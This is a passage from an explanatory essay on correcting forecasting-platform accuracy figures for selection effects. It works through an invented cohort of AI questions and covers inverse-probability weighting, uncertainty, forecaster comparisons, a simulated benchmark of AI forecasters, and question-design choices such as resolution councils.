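| Scored | 108 | 20 | 128 |
| Average Brier score | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.166 |

The platform would publish 0.166, the average over all 128 scored questions. But 12 of the 20 scored long questions resolved early and have deadlines that are still in the future, so under the rule of waiting for the deadline they don't count yet. The other eight average 0.20. Without the 12 early answers, the average is

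(108 × 0.15 + 8 × 0.20) / 116 = 0.153.

This looks like better forecasting, but the mix of questions has also changed. Long questions were 40% of those asked and 16% of those in the published figure, and now they are only 7%. To restore the original mix, the auditor gives the short questions 60% of the weight and the long ones 40%:

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.170.

The corrected figure is close to the published one because two errors nearly cancelled out. Having too few long questions made the average too good, while the early answers made the long questions look harder than they were. The errors could just as easily have shifted the average in the same direction. If the 12 early events had all been ones forecasters thought 80% likely, each would have scored 0.04 and the platform would have published 0.143, while the corrected figure would still be 0.170.

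The auditor has to remove the early answers before weighting. Weighting all 20 scored long questions up to 40% gives 0.190, which is further from 0.170 than the published figure is, because it gives the early answers more influence.

### Inverse-probability weighting

The last step is an example of inverse-probability weighting, which counts each scored question in inverse proportion to its chance of being scored. The corrected average is

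Σ(Sᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ),

where the sums run over the scored questions, Sᵢ is the score of question i, and πᵢ is the probability that a question of its type gets scored. For short questions π is 108/120 = 0.9, so each counts as 1.11 questions. For long ones it is 8/80 = 0.1, so each counts as ten. The weights add up to 200, the number of questions asked.

According to *Missing data approaches for probability regression models with missing outcomes with applications*, statisticians developed the method for surveys, to make results from one population represent another. *Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project* explains it with an example of six people, two of whom have missing ages. Students match each of the two with someone of the same sex and educational stage whose age is known. That age then counts for both people in the pair.

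This works only if the people in each pair are alike. For forecasting questions, the analyst must assume that scored and unscored questions of the same type would have the same average score. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* adds that the analyst must correctly model which cases are missing.

In the invented cohort, the assumption is reasonable for short questions, since 90% of them have scores, but much weaker for long ones. The eight long questions that have come due had the shortest deadlines of the 80, at two years or slightly more, yet they are used to represent questions that run for up to ten years. If accuracy gets worse between two years and ten, 0.170 overstates the accuracy of the forecasts.

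Weighting back to all 200 questions also assumes that the void ones would have scored like the rest. An auditor who thinks the void questions have no true answers can exclude them, which makes the target mix 114 short and 72 long questions. The average is then 0.169, so this choice hardly matters here.

Weighting fails if none of the questions of some type have scores. Suppose 30 of the 80 long questions have deadlines after 2030. Their π is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Treating all 80 long questions as one type, as the calculation above did, avoids the division by zero but hides the lack of scores for those 30. It is more honest to report an average of 0.165 for the other 170 questions and say that nothing is known about the remaining 30. If those 30 eventually average 0.05, the figure for all 200 will be 0.148. If they average 0.30, it will be 0.185.

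Narrower types make the questions within each type more alike but leave fewer scores in each. If the auditor divided the long questions into benchmarks, compute, policy and economics, each type would have only two scored questions on average, and some might have none. Analysts often estimate π with a logistic regression instead, which can use several characteristics at once. But the regression has to be correctly specified, as *Analyzing Left-Truncated Samples with the Cox Model* points out.

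### What eight long questions can support

A different outcome on one of the eight long questions would change the result noticeably. If a question with a forecast of 20% had resolved Yes instead of No, its score would be 0.64 rather than 0.04. That would raise the average for long questions from 0.20 to 0.275 and the corrected average from 0.170 to 0.200.

The auditor can estimate the uncertainty by assuming that the forecasts are calibrated and the questions independent. If a forecast is b, the variance of its Brier score is

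b(1 − b)(1 − 2b)².

If all the forecasts within each type are equally confident, the standard deviation of a single score is about 0.24 for short questions and 0.20 for long ones. This gives the following rough 95% intervals:

| | Scored questions | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 108 | 0.150 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Long | 8 | 0.200 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| Weighted to the mix asked | 116 | 0.170 | 0.11 to 0.23 |

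The short forecasts clearly beat a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, but it is unclear whether the long ones do. The weighted average also beats 0.25, so anyone who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that the long forecasts were good too. The auditor should therefore publish all three rows.

The uneven weights reduce precision. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each question's weight. Here it gives 43, so the 116 scored questions provide about as much precision as 43 equally weighted ones. That figure is too high if the same advance in AI settled several of the eight long questions.

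The auditor can resolve the six overdue questions now, in about 90 minutes if each takes 15. If they all had forecasts of 20%, the corrected average would be between 0.167 and 0.185. The last forecasts on the void questions give similar bounds.

Nobody can look up the 52 answers that aren't due yet. When the deadlines pass, the 12 early answers, which average 0.283, will count again too. The final figure for the cohort will be 0.147 if the 52 average 0.10, and 0.190 if they average 0.25. These figures assume that none of the 52 become void.

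### When selection penalizes good forecasts

Weighting can correct the average, but some kinds of selection also change which forecasts get the best scores. This effect is hard to study with real questions because nobody knows an event's true probability. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by asking 24 AI models about simulated worlds. One simulation was FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete for territory. The researchers played eight games to turn 60, then continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a civilization lost a city in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, the true probability was 30%.

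They could therefore score a forecast f against the true probability q using (f − q)². Most of their 23,241 candidate questions had probabilities near 0% or 100%. For their main set, they chose 750 with probabilities spread evenly between 5% and 95%.

Lee and colleagues use a simple model to show how such a choice could penalize good forecasts. Suppose events have an average probability of 20%, and forecasters know this but can't tell the events apart. The best forecast is 20% every time. Now someone selects questions so that their true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, without telling the forecasters. The expected score of the 20% forecast is

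1/12 + (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.173,

while a constant 50% scores 1/12 = 0.083. The uninformative forecast wins, even though it would have lost by 0.09 on the original questions.

Selecting questions by time horizon doesn't have this effect, because forecasters can see the deadline. If 10% of three-month events and 40% of ten-year events happen, 10% and 40% are the best forecasts however many questions of each kind the platform picks. The mix still changes the average score, but weighting can correct that.

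The researchers then weighted the 750 questions to look more like the candidates. The models' average score barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.143, and their ranking stayed almost the same. A constant 50% forecast worsened from 0.075 to 0.096, so the even spread had helped it, but it still beat every model. Selection therefore doesn't explain why the models did so badly.

Editors of real platforms don't know a question's true probability, but they come close to selecting on it when they keep only the questions that seem most uncertain. To correct for this, an analyst would need a record of the rejected questions and how uncertain each one seemed. Telling forecasters about the selection would also help, because they could allow for it.

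### Comparing two forecasters

Comparisons between forecasters usually survive selection better than averages do. If two people give forecasts p₁ and p₂ for the same event, with true probability b, the expected difference between their scores is

(p₁ − b)² − (p₂ − b)².

The b(1 − b) term, which makes some questions harder than others, cancels out when two people's forecasts are compared. The comparison should cover only questions that both answered, and both must have forecast at the same time, since a later forecaster has more information.

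Even then, the result can depend on the mix of questions. Suppose Ana's score is 0.02 better than Ben's on short questions and 0.05 worse on long ones. Ana is ahead by 0.015 on the 116 scored questions in the audit, but Ben is ahead by 0.008 when those questions are weighted to match the mix the platform asked.

The same thing happened in FreeCiv. Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranked first among the 24 models on the 750 main questions but 18th on a set of rare events. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 22nd on the main questions and first on the rare events. Across the 24 models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.70. Models that generally gave low probabilities did well on the rare events and badly on the main questions.

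Selecting on the outcome can also reverse a comparison between forecasters. Suppose events have a 20% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 20% expects a score of 0.16, and an alarmist who says 60% expects 0.32, where lower is better. But if only the events that happened are scored, the first forecaster gets 0.64 and the alarmist gets 0.16. Hoga and Lehmann describe how this happens after financial crises and pandemics, when people look back only at who predicted them, so someone who always predicts disaster seems more accurate than a skilled forecaster.

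### Planning the next cohort

Platforms can prevent some of these problems by publishing a list of questions before any of them resolve, with each question's type, deadline and scoring time. They should also say in advance how they will weight the questions. In the invented audit, the same forecasts produced averages from 0.153 to 0.190 depending on the method, so someone who chose the method afterwards could pick the one that gave the average they wanted. A fixed list does go out of date. A platform can open a new cohort every year, but spreading the same 200 questions over four years leaves only 20 long ones in each cohort.

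Lee and colleagues had to depart from their plan and replace two of their simulated continuations because the civilization they used to observe the game had been eliminated. They acknowledged that this selected on an outcome, and calculated that each replacement could change an event's overall probability by at most 0.001. Forecasting platforms could report their own exceptions in the same way.

Question writers can also prepare for missing information. Metaculus advises them to name alternative sources and to consider what happens if the main source stops publishing. A question about a model's training compute could resolve using the developer's figure if it appears by the deadline, otherwise use an estimate from a named organization, and be annulled if neither exists. Forecasters would then know how each case affects their scores. But they would also have to predict which source will apply,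 and many won't read long conditions.

Writing a question to resolve No if the developer discloses nothing avoids having to annul it, but makes the forecast harder to interpret. If there is a 60% chance that a model exceeds some size and an independent 30% chance that its developer publishes the number, the correct forecast is 18%. A reader could easily take that to mean that the model will probably be small.

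### Asking about several dates

For long questions, the most useful change is to ask for probabilities by several dates. If the platform had asked for a forecast for the end of 2025 on all 80 long questions, the auditor could have scored up to 80 forecasts instead of eight. The standard error for long questions would have fallen from 0.07 to about 0.02 if the 80 scores varied as much as the eight did. But those scores would measure accuracy over about two years, and the auditor would still have to wait to measure accuracy over ten years.

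Forecasters would also have to do more work, and they may still care more about early points than late ones. Hoga and Lehmann consider offering larger rewards for later results, but the right increase depends on how impatient each forecaster is. Someone who discounts future rewards by 10% a year, compounded continuously, would need a reward 2.7 times as large after ten years, or 1.6 times as large at 5% a year. Offering no rewards would remove the formal incentive, but forecasters would still care about their reputations and might put in less effort. An analyst could try to correct the forecasts afterwards, but would need to know how much each forecaster had exaggerated.

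Even the fixed-date questions that Hoga and Lehmann prefer have drawbacks. Asking about several dates gives an approximate distribution of when an event will happen, but doesn't show when it is likely to happen between those dates. Someone also has to choose dates close enough for forecasters to care about and far enough away to be useful.

### Resolution councils

Some important questions have no published source that could settle them. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests giving these to a resolution council. For example, the council could decide whether an untested AI model would have beaten a benchmark record, or whether a company had substantially weakened its safety policy.

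Metaculus reserves its councils for questions that might be among the site's top 1% in impact. It may replace a member who becomes unavailable. This will matter on ten-year questions, since the new member may interpret the criteria differently from the person forecasters had in mind. Councils on AI will also have conflicts of interest if their members work for the companies involved.

The main drawback is the time required. If three people each spent two hours on each of the 80 long questions, the total would be 480 hours. *Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions for a council but notes that this helps only if the members are willing to do the work.

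A platform could check a council's reliability by giving a sample of its questions to another council. If each council is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, they disagree on a binary question with probability 2e(1 − e). If they disagree on 10% of the questions, each is wrong about 5% of the time. The true error rate could be higher, since both councils might make the same mistakes.

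### Publishing the void questions

When a question becomes void, the platform could add it to a public list with the reason, the date and the last forecast. This would take little work, and the auditor in the example could work out bounds for all 14 void questions in a few minutes. The list should also include a forecast from a fixed earlier time, such as a week after opening, because the last forecast may reflect the news that made the question void.

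A platform might hesitate to publish such a list because it draws attention to questions that went wrong. Some forecasters may also complain that they deserved points.

### Clean questions and important ones

A platform could have very few void questions if it asked only about things that are easy to look up. Metaculus recommends replacing a vague question with several precise ones. Instead of asking whether the US will decline as a world power, a writer can ask about its rank by GDP, the dollar's role as a reserve currency, and the national debt. These questions will have clear answers, but people can still disagree about whether the US has declined.

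A narrow question can also miss the outcome it was meant to track. Suppose forecasters are asked whether Congress will pass a particular AI bill, and Congress instead copies the bill's text into a defence spending law. The question resolves No even though the policy became law. Asking about "a law like this one" would track the policy better, but someone would have to decide which laws are similar enough.

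No sharp line separates questions that a platform can use from those it can't. *Long list of AI questions* calls its boundary "fairly arbitrary" and says more of its questions will probably suit Manifold than Metaculus, which has stricter standards. *AI safety forecasting questions* recommends leaving some questions to researchers, who could write a report or make a rough estimate instead of holding a tournament.

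Platforms should ask some of the messier questions anyway and report them separately. In the invented cohort, 7% of the questions are void. If the platform replaced 30 typical questions with more important ones and a third of those became void, the void rate would rise to about 11%. A reader who saw only that rate might think the platform had become careless.
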